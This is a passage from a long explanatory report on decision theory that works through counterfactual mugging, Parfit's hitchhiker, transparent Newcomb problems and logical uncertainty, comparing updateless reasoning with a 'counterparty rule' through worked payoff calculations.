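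Defenders reply that MacAskill looks only at the case in which the predictor erred. Someone who would take Left even on seeing a bomb there will almost always find Left empty and save $100. Defenders therefore think it is a mistake to judge the policy by the rare exception. A reader who agrees with MacAskill can answer that the person choosing has seen the bomb and knows they are in that exception.

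A less violent example supports the same reply. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 or lose $1, but the predictor pays a win only if it expects that you would have paid a loss. People who honour their losses gain 50 cents per bet on average. People who follow Guaranteed Payoffs keep their dollar after a loss, since they can do so without consequences, and therefore never collect on a win. The example is persuasive partly because you agreed to the bet. In counterfactual mugging you agreed to nothing, and a person could consistently honour bets and still refuse to pay Omega.

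Part of the disagreement is over whether to evaluate the act or the disposition behind it. MacAskill points out that the claim that some agents "get more utility" is unclear until you say which of the two you are evaluating. His principle applies only to the act.

The counterparty rule does not help in choosing between them. It determines how much of its knowledge an agent should set aside if the agent is already willing to set aside some, and MacAskill denies that you should set aside any. The rule does narrow the dispute, though. Both sides refuse to pay the opportunist, and both refuse to pay an Omega that was 99.5% sure of tails when it adopted the terms, if you know its signal and it considers only what you would do after that signal. They still disagree about an Omega that did not know the outcome, or did not know enough about it, when it adopted the terms.

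### Is the average circular?

Chris Leong, who has written several forum posts on the problem, accepts that you should pay but objects to the usual argument for it, that payers do better on average. Leong calls this argument circular because the average includes the heads branch, which you know to be unreal, and the argument was supposed to establish whether unreal branches should count. Repeating that refusers would have missed out if the coin had landed heads doesn't help either, since refusers agree with that and deny that it matters.

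In an exchange on Leong's post, a respondent replied that counting only the tails branch also assumes something in dispute, namely that you should judge acts by what you now know. The respondent argued that people do decision theory ahead of time, to guide choices they have yet to face. On this view, anyone thinking about counterfactual mugging today has to allow for both heads and tails, since the problem makes no sense otherwise. When both are still possible, a decision procedure that leads you to pay looks better than one that leads you to refuse.

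Leong granted this for future muggings. He was concerned with the one already under way, whose terms Omega adopted before you had thought about muggings. He also asked readers to imagine losing a hand instead of a small sum, with their life at stake had the coin landed the other way. The respondent still thought the trade was good, but conceded that an agent might reasonably refuse some muggings before it learned better, as long as it did not refuse forever.

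I find no way for either side to win this exchange on its own terms.

Each assumes what the other denies, so Leong looked for a case in which people who refuse to pay do worse in the branch they are actually in.

### Paying on both sides of the coin

Leong and the forum member Cousin_it independently came up with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin and tells you the result. If it is heads, Omega asks you for $100, and then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If it is tails, Omega asks you for $100, and then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You have four possible policies, because you can pay or refuse on each result.

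| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

People who always pay end up with $9,900 whichever way the coin falls, and people who never pay end up with nothing, so we can see that always paying is better without averaging over the branches. Yet an agent that reasons only about the branch it is in will refuse. On heads, the $10,000 depends on what it would have done on tails, so refusing seems to leave it $100 better off, and on tails it reasons the same way.

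The later version in Leong's *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the reward with a threat and sets out the order of events. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything, including the result of the toss, and asks you for $1. After you choose, it opens the envelope, and if it predicted that you would not have paid, it does $1 million of damage to you.

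This is a hard test for the counterparty rule, because Omega knows the result of the toss when it makes its prediction. If the rule uses what Omega knew at that moment, you don't set aside any of your own information. Your act on heads can't affect what happens to you on heads, so you keep your dollar. You would also have kept it on tails, so you lose $1 million either way. You avoid this loss if the rule uses what Omega knew after adopting the procedure but before tossing the coin, although Leong's list of steps doesn't include such a time. Looking for links works without assuming there was such a time, because the damage on each side of the coin depends on your choice on the other.

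Several readers were not persuaded. One said that the other outcome did not exist, so it did not concern him. Others replied that he had just told everyone what he would have done on the other side, and that Omega would punish him for it. A more careful objection is that this case gives you a selfish reason to pay, which Nesov's case does not. You probably decide the same way on heads as on tails, so paying now is good evidence that you would have paid on the other side, and hence that you are about to receive $10,000. An evidential decision theorist who believes in that correlation would also pay. Someone could therefore pay here and refuse Nesov's Omega without contradiction.

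Leong agreed that the case does not commit anyone to paying in the original problem. He suggested weakening the correlation by making the price $200 on one side and $100 on the other, so that your decision on one side would be weaker evidence of your decision on the other. His main, narrower conclusion is that considering only the possibilities consistent with what you know is a mistake as a general principle, because people who follow it can do worse in every possibility, including the real one.

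### Caring about how the coin landed

Demski has proposed a reason to refuse Nesov's Omega that does not depend on that principle. In *Coherent Care*, where he also argues for judging ways of deciding by their average result, he suggests that an agent may prefer to avoid the deal because it wants good results in the real world rather than in some other one. On this view, an agent can be unsure what it cares about as well as what is true, including whether it cares how the coin really landed.

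The suggestion builds on a procedure in Demski's *Geometric UDT*, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. He devised it for an artificial agent that has to learn what people value. Suppose that people love either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and that whichever they love, they want it in every possible world. If rainbows are slightly easier to make, an updateless agent will make rainbows everywhere, even after learning that people love puppies. Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Each can fall back on what it would get from an agent that updates in the ordinary way. The agent then picks the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over this fallback policy, π₀:

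Π [EV(π | Hᵢ) − EV(π₀ | Hᵢ)],

where the product runs over the hypotheses Hᵢ. No hypothesis can lose out entirely for the benefit of the others.

The two hypotheses can also be heads and tails (an application worked out here). In Nesov's case, the fallback is to refuse, which gives each side nothing. With a policy of paying, the heads side gains $10,000 and the tails side loses $100. The tails side does better without a bargain, so no bargain is made and the agent refuses. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, paying on both sides gives each side $9,900 more than the fallback, so both accept and the agent pays. These results match the pattern that Leong's critics defended.

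In Demski's bargain, the tails side can block the deal even if Omega was completely ignorant, because the agent has decided that the coin bears on whose interests count. Under the counterparty rule, the agent sets the coin aside because Omega could not take it into account. An agent who treats the coin as an ordinary unknown fact needs this rule for Nesov's case, but one who treats it as Demski's bargain does can do without the rule.

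Even if the coin had a 99.9% chance of landing heads, making the policy of paying worth $9,989.90 before the toss, the tails side would still block it to save $100. Weighting each side by its probability, as Demski considers doing, does not change this, because a side that loses anything by the deal still does better with the fallback. Demski says that he has not fully worked out the picture and is unsure of its details.

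## Parfit's hitchhiker: facts that depend on the prediction itself

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the fact you would have to set aside comes about only because of a prediction, whereas in counterfactual mugging the coin lands the same way whatever Omega predicts about you.

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the case. In the version in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), his car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he promises the only other driver there, a stranger, a great reward for taking him home. He can't pay until they arrive. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives away a lie, and "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can tell and leaves him in the desert for the night.

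*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a later version with higher stakes, in which an agent dying in the desert values its life at $1,000,000. A driver offers it a ride to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine there. The driver can't enforce payment, but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky remarks in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that the driver, unlike Omega, acts for understandable reasons.

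Under causal decision theory you refuse to pay, because nothing you do in the city can put you back in the desert. Under evidential decision theory you also refuse, because you already know you are in the city, and paying would give you no further evidence of it. If you know this about yourself, you can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves without you.

### What the driver can know

When the driver decides, he can consider the price, the cost of the trip and whatever your face and answers reveal about your character, but not the fact that you reached the city, because that depends on his decision. An agent that follows the counterparty rule therefore sets aside its arrival and keeps everything else it knows.

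Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't raise the question that made counterfactual mugging hard, which is which moment counts, because the driver could not have known the result of his decision before making it. In the notation used earlier, your arrival is part of the response R, not the world w. An agent that updates on its arrival treats something that varies with its policy as a fixed feature of the world.

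To see when paying is worthwhile, let V be the value of your life, c the price, and a the probability that the driver reads you correctly, whether you would pay or not. Count being left in the desert as zero. If you would pay, he takes you with probability a, and you end up with V − c. If you would refuse, he takes you only by mistake, with probability 1 − a, and you keep the whole of V. Paying is the better policy when

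a(V − c) > (1 − a)V.

Collecting the terms in a gives a(2V − c) > V, so the condition is

a > V / (2V − c).

The derivation and the other calculations in this section are original to this report. For V = $1,000,000 and c = $1,000, the threshold is about 0.50025, so the driver has to predict only slightly better than a coin toss for paying to be the better policy. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A higher price raises the threshold. If the driver wanted $500,000, he would have to be right more than two thirds of the time for paying to be better.

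Accuracy here has to mean that the driver's decision depends on what you would do. Suppose 99 out of 100 hitchhikers pay, and a driver therefore picks up everyone. He is right about 99% of them, but he would have taken you whatever you planned, so you save $1,000 by refusing. If t is the chance he takes someone who would pay, and f the chance he takes someone who would refuse, paying is better when t(V − c) > fV. With the figures above and t at 90%, f has to be below 89.91%, so a gap of just over 0.09 percentage points is enough.

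### Promising and being able to promise

Parfit considers whether the hitchhiker could solve the problem by deciding to keep the promise, since making that decision would be better for him. Parfit answers that a man who knows he is never self-denying also knows he won't pay, and can't decide to do what he knows he won't do.

An agent that follows the counterparty rule doesn't have this difficulty. In the city it will again compare policies from the driver's position and find that paying is worth $989,010 and refusing $10,000. It can foresee this in the desert, so its promise is sincere. Academian and Heighn, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, describe a similar process under functional decision theory. While you talk to the driver, you predict your later choice by running a model of your own decision procedure, so if you pay in the city, the model pays too. An agent doesn't have to be fully updateless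 to reason like this. Yudkowsky says an agent following timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of functional decision theory, would also pay, because it reasons that if its procedure had led it to refuse, it would have died in the desert.

Parfit himself thought that, on the theory that each person should make his own life go as well as possible, it would be irrational not to make yourself trustworthy if you could, but also irrational to pay when you believe that paying will be worse for you. He denied that this makes the theory condemn itself, because it doesn't tell people in this position to be never self-denying. David Gauthier revised the theory so that it would not judge the disposition rational and the act irrational. As Parfit (2001) describes the revision, a disposition is rational if having it is expected to be best for you, and an act is rational if it results from such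 a disposition. A traveller who has become trustworthy pays on either view, but only Gauthier would call the payment rational.

### When the driver is never wrong

The problem is hardest to state exactly when the driver is a perfect predictor. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* points out that an agent that never pays can't be in the city if the driver is perfect. Asking what it would do there starts from a contradiction, from which anything follows. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, notes a more general difficulty. A good decision procedure always gives the same output for the same input, so an agent has to suppose something impossible to consider any act other than the one it will choose.

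You could assume that the driver sometimes makes mistakes. In the forum post's example, someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver picks up everyone if it is 1 and judges perfectly otherwise. An agent that never pays could then reach the city. But this changes the problem, since someone might reasonably treat a perfect driver differently from a nearly perfect one.

The post's solution is to have the driver predict how you respond to an input. Even if you could never be in the city, there is a fact about what you would do if you received the sights and sounds of arriving there. Updateless decision theory already works in much this way, because its policies can cover inputs that the agent could never receive.

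The driver with the random number is also a useful test of the counterparty rule. Suppose he always tells you on arrival if the number was 1. If it was, he knew that when he picked you up and would have taken you whatever you planned, so you take the number into account and keep your $1,000. If he never reveals the number, you should pay, because only one payer in 10,000 would have had the ride anyway.

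### News that arrives in the city

An agent that sets aside the fact that it arrived can still respond to what it finds in the city. Suppose there is a 1% chance that you fall ill when you get there and need the $1,000 for medicine that is worth $500,000 to you. You can afford to buy the medicine or pay the driver but not both, and he can't wait for his money. While you are still in the desert, you both know the odds, and he reads your whole policy correctly.

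If you would pay him in every case, your policy is worth

$1,000,000 − $1,000 − 0.01 × $500,000 = $994,000.

If your policy is to pay him unless you are ill, you spend $1,000 either way, on him or on the medicine, and never go without treatment. That policy is worth $999,000 if he still takes you.

Whether the driver takes a hitchhiker who would pay unless ill depends on what the trip costs him. He expects 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 from that hitchhiker. If the trip costs $500, he accepts. If it costs $995, he would lose $5 on average, so he takes only people who would pay even when ill.

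| Your policy in the city | What the driver expects | Value to you if the trip costs him $500 | Value to you if the trip costs him $995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1,000 | $994,000 | $994,000 |
| Pay unless you are ill | $990 | $999,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

So if you are ill, you should buy the medicine if the trip cost him $500, and pay him and go without the medicine if it cost him $995. In both cases you compare the policies using the 1% chance of illness you faced in the desert, even though you know whether you are ill by the time you act. An agent that ignored whether it was ill would always pay, and would lose $5,000 on average with the driver whose trip cost $500. An agent that updated on everything would keep the money whether it was ill or not, so neither driver would give it a ride.

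In a comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky argues that an agent that uses news in this way never needs to stay ignorant of anything. The post's author agreed, but thought it was still hard to decide when to let an act depend on later information. Doing so helps an agent respond well in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others, and no rule for when to do it works whatever the agent's beliefs are.

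If you are the hitchhiker and don't know the driver's costs, you face a small version of this problem. Making the exception gains you $5,000 if the trip costs him $500, but loses you the ride if it costs him $995. You would have to be about 99.5% sure that his costs were low for the exception to be worth making. If you can bargain, you can do better by promising him $1,006 unless you are ill. That offers him about $996 on average, which covers even the expensive trip, and the arrangement is worth about $998,994 to you.

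The exception also has to be specific. A commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?* did not want every promise to be void whenever their future self thinks it stupid, because this would weaken oaths too much. Every payment looks stupid to a hitchhiker who updates on having arrived, so that exception would cover every case and the driver could expect nothing, whereas the exception for illness costs him $10 on average.

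### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in box A and either $1,000,000 or nothing in box B. You can take both boxes or only B, and she fills B only if she predicted that you would take only B. In the usual version you can't see into B. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant, which they credit to Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills B only if she predicted that you would take only B if you saw that both boxes were full. Suppose you see that both are full.

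Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, since you can see that the $1,000,000 is there. Under the counterparty rule, you take only B. The predictor couldn't take B's contents into account because she was still deciding what they would be, so you ignore them when you choose, just as the hitchhiker ignores having arrived.

Suppose she is right 99% of the time, and that you would take A if you found B empty. Leaving A when both boxes are full is then worth $990,010, and taking both is worth $11,000. Each figure is $1,000 more than the corresponding figure in the desert case, because someone who finds B empty still gets the $1,000 in A, while the abandoned hitchhiker gets nothing. Adding the same sum to every outcome doesn't change which policy is best, so the accuracy threshold is again about 0.50025. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems "precisely equivalent".

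Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the stories are told, since one brings to mind money left on the table and the other death in the desert. They also mention the moral overtones of the hitchhiker's case, but these might justify treating the two cases differently. The hitchhiker made a promise to someone who then saved their life, while nobody promised the predictor anything. A person who pays the driver out of honesty or gratitude can consistently take both boxes. The equivalence is a problem only for someone who thinks that a purely selfish agent should pay the driver and take both boxes.

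Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that followers of either standard theory, if warned in advance, would bind themselves to leave A. An evidential decision theorist would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether B is full. They think an agent should be able to get the same result without such measures, by acting as it would have committed itself to act. Their main argument is that people who leave A almost always find B full. On Parfit's view, though, the money these people collect shows only that their disposition is worth having.

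A more recent objection concerns realistic predictors. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that a Newcomb case only needs a predictor accurate enough for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box, which in the usual version with these sums means an accuracy above 50.05%. Neal describes such cases in concrete detail and argues that taking both boxes is rational in them.

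How far this conflicts with the counterparty rule depends on how the prediction works. A predictor who relied only on your age and occupation might do better than chance, but her prediction would stay the same whichever policy you chose. Like the driver who picks up everyone, she gives you no reason to forgo the $1,000. If she instead predicts by following your reasoning about the boxes, changing your policy would change her prediction, so an agent that follows the rule leaves box A behind.

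### Who receives the gain

Demski's distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, discussed earlier with the owner's clean report, is also relevant to the hitchhiker. He calls a case "all-upside" if the agent that chooses updatelessly gets the gain itself, as in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent can calculate what the predictor will do. He calls it "mixed-upside" if the gain goes to other possible selves, as in counterfactual mugging. He thinks it is quite possible to build a decision theory that gets only the all-upside gains, but unlikely that any natural theory would get only the mixed-upside ones.

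A reader replied that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case, and that the cases differ in whether the self who is choosing would still exist if it chose otherwise. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks you for money on tails whatever you would do. In Agent Simulates Predictor, you can "destroy the world" you are in by acting differently. Demski agreed and restated his division in terms of commitments. Every commitment rules out some possible worlds, and the result is definitely an improvement in all-upside cases but a gamble in mixed-upside cases.

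With a perfect driver, a hitchhiker who pays comes out ahead overall. Paying loses $1,000 if you consider only what happens after you arrive, but the person who pays at the cash machine is also the one who got the ride, whereas in counterfactual mugging your counterpart on heads collects the gain. If you were going to refuse to pay, the driver wouldn't have given you the ride and you would never have reached the machine.

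If the driver misreads the same 1% of people whatever their policy, then some payers die in the desert who would have lived had they been refusers. The policy of paying harms them, though it helps the other 99%. In the version with the random number, everyone who would pay gets a ride, but one in 10,000 of them pays for a ride they would have gotten anyway.

The transparent boxes also become a mixed-upside case if the predictor fills B only when she expects that you would leave A on seeing B *empty*. At 99% accuracy, the best policy is to leave A if B is empty and take both if B is full, which is worth $990,990 on average. But anyone who follows it and finds B empty gets nothing, for the sake of possible selves who found it full. In MacAskill's bomb example, too, the disputed act comes up only after the predictor has made a mistake.

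Illness in the city can have the same effect without any mistake. With the driver whose trip costs $995, an ill hitchhiker who pays ends up with $499,000, which is still much better than dying in the desert. Now suppose the untreated illness is so bad that the medicine is worth $2,000,000. The policy of always paying is still worth $979,000 when judged in the desert, because of the possible selves who stay healthy, but a payer who falls ill ends up at −$1,001,000 and would have been better off without the ride.

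This is a problem for philosophers who hold that you should carry out a plan if you do better by acting on it. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) noticed the problem in deterrent threats, because someone whose threat has failed may do worse by carrying it out than if they had never made it. A risky promise can turn out the same way. Under the counterparty rule, the ill hitchhiker still pays, because the driver could not know who would fall ill. An agent that accepted only all-upside deals would refuse to pay, and a driver with costs of $995 would leave it in the desert.

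## Facts that one side cannot compute

The driver in the desert couldn't know who would fall ill in the city, because nobody had fallen ill yet. A counterparty can also be uncertain about a fact that is already fixed. For example, the definition of pi fixes every one of its digits, so learning a distant digit takes only calculation. Uncertainty about a fact of this kind is called logical uncertainty.

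The usual rules of probability don't allow for uncertainty about the result of a calculation. They assign a probability of 1 to anything that follows from statements with a probability of 1, so a person who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic ought to be certain of every digit of pi. Yet someone who hasn't calculated a particular digit can sensibly bet on it being odd as they would on a coin toss.

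### A digit in place of the coin

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a forum post from 2012, takes up a form of counterfactual mugging that it credits to Wei Dai. Omega looks at the millionth digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would have paid on even. By the time Omega asks, you have enough computing power to check the digit yourself. But you had to settle how you would decide earlier, when you couldn't check and gave odd and even the same chance. (A laptop can now find the millionth digit in about a second, so think of one much further out.)

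The post argues that you should pay, by imagining an AI that writes another program:

1. The AI has to write a program, P, that will meet Omega in its place. The AI can't calculate the digit, but P will be able to, and the AI gets whatever P wins or loses.
2. The only thing about P that matters is whether it pays when asked.
3. Choosing P therefore amounts to taking or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
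4. The AI gives each an even chance, so the bet is worth $4,950, and it should write a P that pays.

P will then pay even when it has a proof that the digit is even. An AI that never wants to replace itself with something better would have to decide as P does. It would need a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements, and would keep giving weight to a world with an odd digit even after proving the digit is even. The post calls this conclusion startling. When P pays, it is as sure of the digit as it is that 2+2=4, so the AI would also seem to have to accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2+2=5.

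Some readers hesitated to accept that. One tentatively concluded that you shouldn't pay, because an observation shows you which possible world you are in, while a calculation can show you that some of those worlds were never possible. On this view, working out a digit is more like finding out what you care about, which is close to the reason for refusing Nesov's Omega under Demski's bargain. Another reader thought logical priors were very likely the right answer to what kind of AI to write, but that it was much harder to say what decision theory to follow yourself.

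### What the predictor could compute

The argument about P supports a weaker conclusion than the one feared in the post. It depends on the AI being unsure of the digit when it writes P, whereas anyone writing a program already knows that 2+2=4. A commenter made this point about 1=1. An agent that had known in advance that 1=1 would never have committed to paying, so it isn't clear that an updateless agent should pay either.

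Under the counterparty rule, which facts you use depends on what Omega could have calculated when it adopted the terms. If Omega could not have calculated the digit then, you ignore it, even if you can easily calculate it now. Omega could add 2 and 2, so you use that fact, and a deal that pays out only if 2+2=5 is worth −$100 to you.

One reader objected that if the digit is odd, there seems to be no fact for Omega to ask about, because a correct check could never show you that the digit is even. Omega has to reason about an impossible situation, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of such reasoning. Another reader suggested a way around this for agents that are programs. If one part of your program finds the digit and another decides whether to pay, Omega can read the second part and see what it does with either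 answer.

A two-stage version avoids the difficulty. In the first stage, when nobody can calculate the digit, Omega estimates the chance p that you would pay $1 if it turned out to be odd. In the second stage, when everybody can calculate it, Omega gives you $10 with probability p if the digit is even, and you choose whether to pay the $1 if it is odd. Your expected gain is ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50 if you are certain to pay and zero if you are certain to refuse. Omega never has to suppose that false arithmetic is true, because it makes its estimate while it still regards both odd and even as possible.

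### How the predictor chose its question

Omega's motives can't affect how a tossed coin lands. A commenter under the 2012 post pointed out that they can affect a bet on a digit of pi, because Omega had some reason for choosing that digit. You might give a statement even odds if you knew nothing about who chose it, and still be foolish to bet on it with someone who picked it in order to win.

A predictor that picks a digit it can't compute offers a fair bet, worth $4,950 at the stakes above. One that searches for complicated false statements, like the one mentioned earlier, will always ask for $100 and never pay. Suppose you give probability z to having met the second kind. A policy of paying is then worth

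(1 − z) × $4,950 − z × $100,

which is positive as long as z is below about 98%. (This calculation and those that follow are worked out here, except where a source is named.) The threshold is so high only because the prize is a hundred times the payment. With a prize of $300, the fair bet would be worth $100, and you should refuse once you thought a search more likely than not.

Omega could also make the choice fair in a way you can check, such as by tossing a coin to decide whether odd or even digits win. It would then make no difference who could calculate the digit. In another example from the same discussion, Omega rewards you if the ten-billionth digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5. It chose those numbers because people have ten fingers, and it chose to reward you instead of punishing you by a rule about the positions of letters in the two words. One participant said that if he could verify this,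 he would give the reward a 30% chance, even if Omega had used the tenth digit, which anyone can look up.

A fair choice of question also removes most of the strangeness about 2+2=5. Suppose Omega fills a drum with slips of paper, half with true sums and half with false ones, and draws one. On a true sum it gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on a false one, and on a false sum it asks for $100. It draws "2+2=5" and asks you to pay. Omega knew that the sum was false, but it set its terms without knowing which slip it would draw, so you ignore which slip came up and pay. You would have received the $10,000 if Omega had drawn a true sum such as "2+2=4", and that outcome involves nothing impossible. In the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski says that an Omega that asks you to pay over a plain contradiction looks like a cheapskate, but that you might go along with it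 if you knew that its procedure was equally likely to pick true sentences.

### Proofs of three lengths

Another comment under that post turns the mugging into a short program, in which computing power is measured by the length of the proofs that each party can search. The agent searches only short proofs. The predictor searches medium ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely, and there is a short proof that they are. Settling the digit takes a long proof. The program for the world goes through three cases in order:

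- If the digit is even and the agent pays, the agent loses $100.
- Otherwise, if the digit is odd and there is a medium proof that the agent pays if the digit is even, the agent gains $10,000.
- Otherwise, the agent gets nothing.

The agent's program first goes through every short proof of a statement of the form "if I choose X, I get Y if the digit is even and Z if it is odd". It then chooses the X for which it found the highest total, Y + Z. Adding the two amounts treats odd and even as equally likely.

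If the agent pays, the predictor can simulate it and so has a medium-length proof that it pays. That proof also shows that the agent pays if the digit is even. The agent therefore loses $100 if the digit is even and gains $10,000 if it is odd, for a total of $9,900. This reasoning uses only facts with short proofs, so the agent will find it.

Refusing would look better only if the agent could refuse and still gain the $10,000 when the digit is odd. For that, the predictor would need a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. But if the agent refuses, the predictor can simulate the refusal, and so has a medium-length proof that the agent refuses. Together, the two proofs would give a medium-length proof that the digit isn't even, but by assumption the digit takes a long proof to settle. So the agent finds nothing better than $9,900, and it pays.

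This last step relies on the digit being hard, which we stipulated but the agent can't prove. As far as it can tell, there might be a medium proof that the digit is odd. The predictor could then prove any statement that begins "if the digit is even", including "if the digit is even, the agent pays", so it would give $10,000 even to agents that refuse to pay. To rule this out, the agent would have to show that no medium proof settles the digit. Because a contradiction would let medium proofs prove anything, this would also show that they never lead to a contradiction, which short proofs can't do.

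The agent therefore never works out what refusing would bring, and it pays because paying is the only option for which it has found a total. Reducing the prize to $50 shows the fault. Paying now has a total of −$50 and refusing has a total of $0, but the agent still pays because it finds a proof only about paying. According to the comment, an agent too weak to calculate the digit also can't prove that the digit is hard to calculate.

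### How long to think before choosing

Demski replied that an agent might not need a proof. It could guess that a digit is hard to compute from experience, or from cryptographers' assumptions about which problems are hard. If it has no basis for a guess, it is right to allow for the chance that the predictor knows the answer.

In the model, that allowance is small. Suppose you give probability h that the digit was too hard for the predictor to compute. If it was, paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing. If it wasn't, everyone gets the $10,000 on odd, so paying loses you $100 on even, or $50 on average. Paying is better when h × $4,950 is more than (1 − h) × $50, which is when h is above 1%.

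Demski had in mind a logical inductor for making guesses of this kind. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a market in which many simple programs bet on the statements, and its prices improve the longer it runs. His *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes running the market briefly and using its prices to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the prices from a much longer run. If the digit is too hard for the short run, the agent chooses to pay and sticks to that choice even after the long run reveals the digit. If someone instead offers the agent an ordinary bet on the digit, the best policy is to wait for the long run and bet according to its result.

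Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because nothing in it determines how short the short run should be. If the run is too long, it will have found the digit, and the agent will refuse to pay. If it is too short, the market's prices will still be nonsense, and the agent may commit itself to a terrible policy. According to the comment thread, Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very beginning and deciding at once how to respond, but Demski answered that the market's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise one. Richard Ngo asked whether an even shorter run could choose how to use the short one. A later commenter replied that extra layers protect better against learning too much but also rely more on the silliest stage, so the trade-off remains.

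Under the counterparty rule, the early run in the mugging should know about as much as the predictor could have worked out. That knowledge is hard to separate from everything else. You can set a coin toss aside and keep the rest of what you know, but a mathematical fact is connected to many others. Demski gave the example of a mugging over whether a large number is prime, and asked how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use.

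The answer can reverse the decision. Suppose a public lottery draws a 100-digit number, and a predictor working by hand tries some small primes and finds that none divide it. The predictor then promises $10,000 if the number is prime, but only to people who would pay $100 if a number that had passed the same tests was composite. Your computer shows that the number is composite. The usual estimate of how common primes are implies that the policy of paying was worth the following amounts.

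| Divisors the predictor tried | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | −$56 |
| 2 | 0.87% | −$12 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.31% | +$32 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1.63% | +$65 |

With this predictor, you should pay if it got as far as 3 and refuse if it stopped at 2. So the rule answers Demski's question if you know how far the predictor got and its tests form a clear list. If the predictor reasons from hunches and half-remembered theorems, there is no such list, and you have to estimate what probability of a prime those hunches supported.

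### An agent that already has the digits

Setting a digit aside also requires a state of information in which you didn't have it. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that hasn't been given any theorems, and it assigns probabilities to sequences of bits. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that a powerful one's probabilities already reflect the late digits of pi, even if it has no information about pi. A short program generates the digits, while a sequence that matches pi for a long way and then differs takes a longer program. The inductor favours sequences with short programs, so once it has seen enough of the early digits, it gives high probability to the true late ones. This is why the post's attempt to build an updateless agent from such an inductor failed. The inductor can be uncertain which mathematical theory it is dealing with without being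 uncertain how a calculation will come out.

This leads to an argument against paying. Suppose that if a distant binary digit of pi is 1, Omega gives $2 to agents whose policy is to pay, and if it is 0, Omega asks for $1. Suppose also that the inductor runs to its limit, so that it has in effect unlimited time, and sees enough early digits before choosing a policy. If the distant digit is 1, the inductor gives almost all its probability to 1 and chooses to pay, since the expected value of paying is nearly $2 and Omega will never actually ask. If the digit is 0, the expected value of paying is nearly −$1, and it refuses. It therefore gains $2 in the first case and loses nothing in the second, and no agent could do better in either.

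That result comes from letting the agent know the digit when it chooses its policy. The mugging assumes that the agent can't answer the question in advance. An inductor that has run only briefly would give even odds on a digit far beyond what it can compute, and it would pay.

The second part of the argument concerns how Omega imagines a different digit. A universal inductor contains traders that find digits of pi in many ways, some of them disguised. Omega would have to alter all of these calculations to make the inductor believe in a false digit, and it might alter only the obvious ones. Two inductors that always act alike could then be treated differently because of how they work inside, and no choice of policy can guard against that. This is a good objection to an Omega that tampers with the agent's arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to the two-stage version above, which involves no tampering.

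*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a harder case, in which the agent knows one bit, b, that a much more powerful predictor does not. The agent can take $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had b been 0. With a reward of $1,000 and the predictor's even odds on b, taking the $5 only when b is 0 is worth ½ × $5 + ½ × $1,010 = $507.50, while always taking the $10 is worth $10. An agent that once had even odds on b can use those earlier odds to choose its policy, and so take the $5 when b is 0. But if the agent's probabilities have included b from the start, it has no earlier odds to use. The counterparty rule uses the agent's probabilities, which give no chance of a different b, so the agent takes the $10.

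### Agent Simulates Predictor

In the cases so far, the agent could calculate a fact that the predictor couldn't. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem that *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits to Gary Drescher, that fact is the prediction. The setup is the usual Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can't see into box B. The predictor has limited computing power, but it understands how the agent reasons. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole calculation and find out what is in B.

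An agent that uses the result will take both boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better either way. If the calculation shows that B is full, both boxes together hold $1,001,000 and B alone holds $1,000,000. If B is empty, both hold $1,000 and B alone holds nothing. The predictor can foresee this choice without running the agent's enormous calculation, because it only needs to know that the agent will treat the prediction as settled, whatever it is. So it leaves B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent, unable to find out the prediction, might have taken B alone and received $1,000,000.

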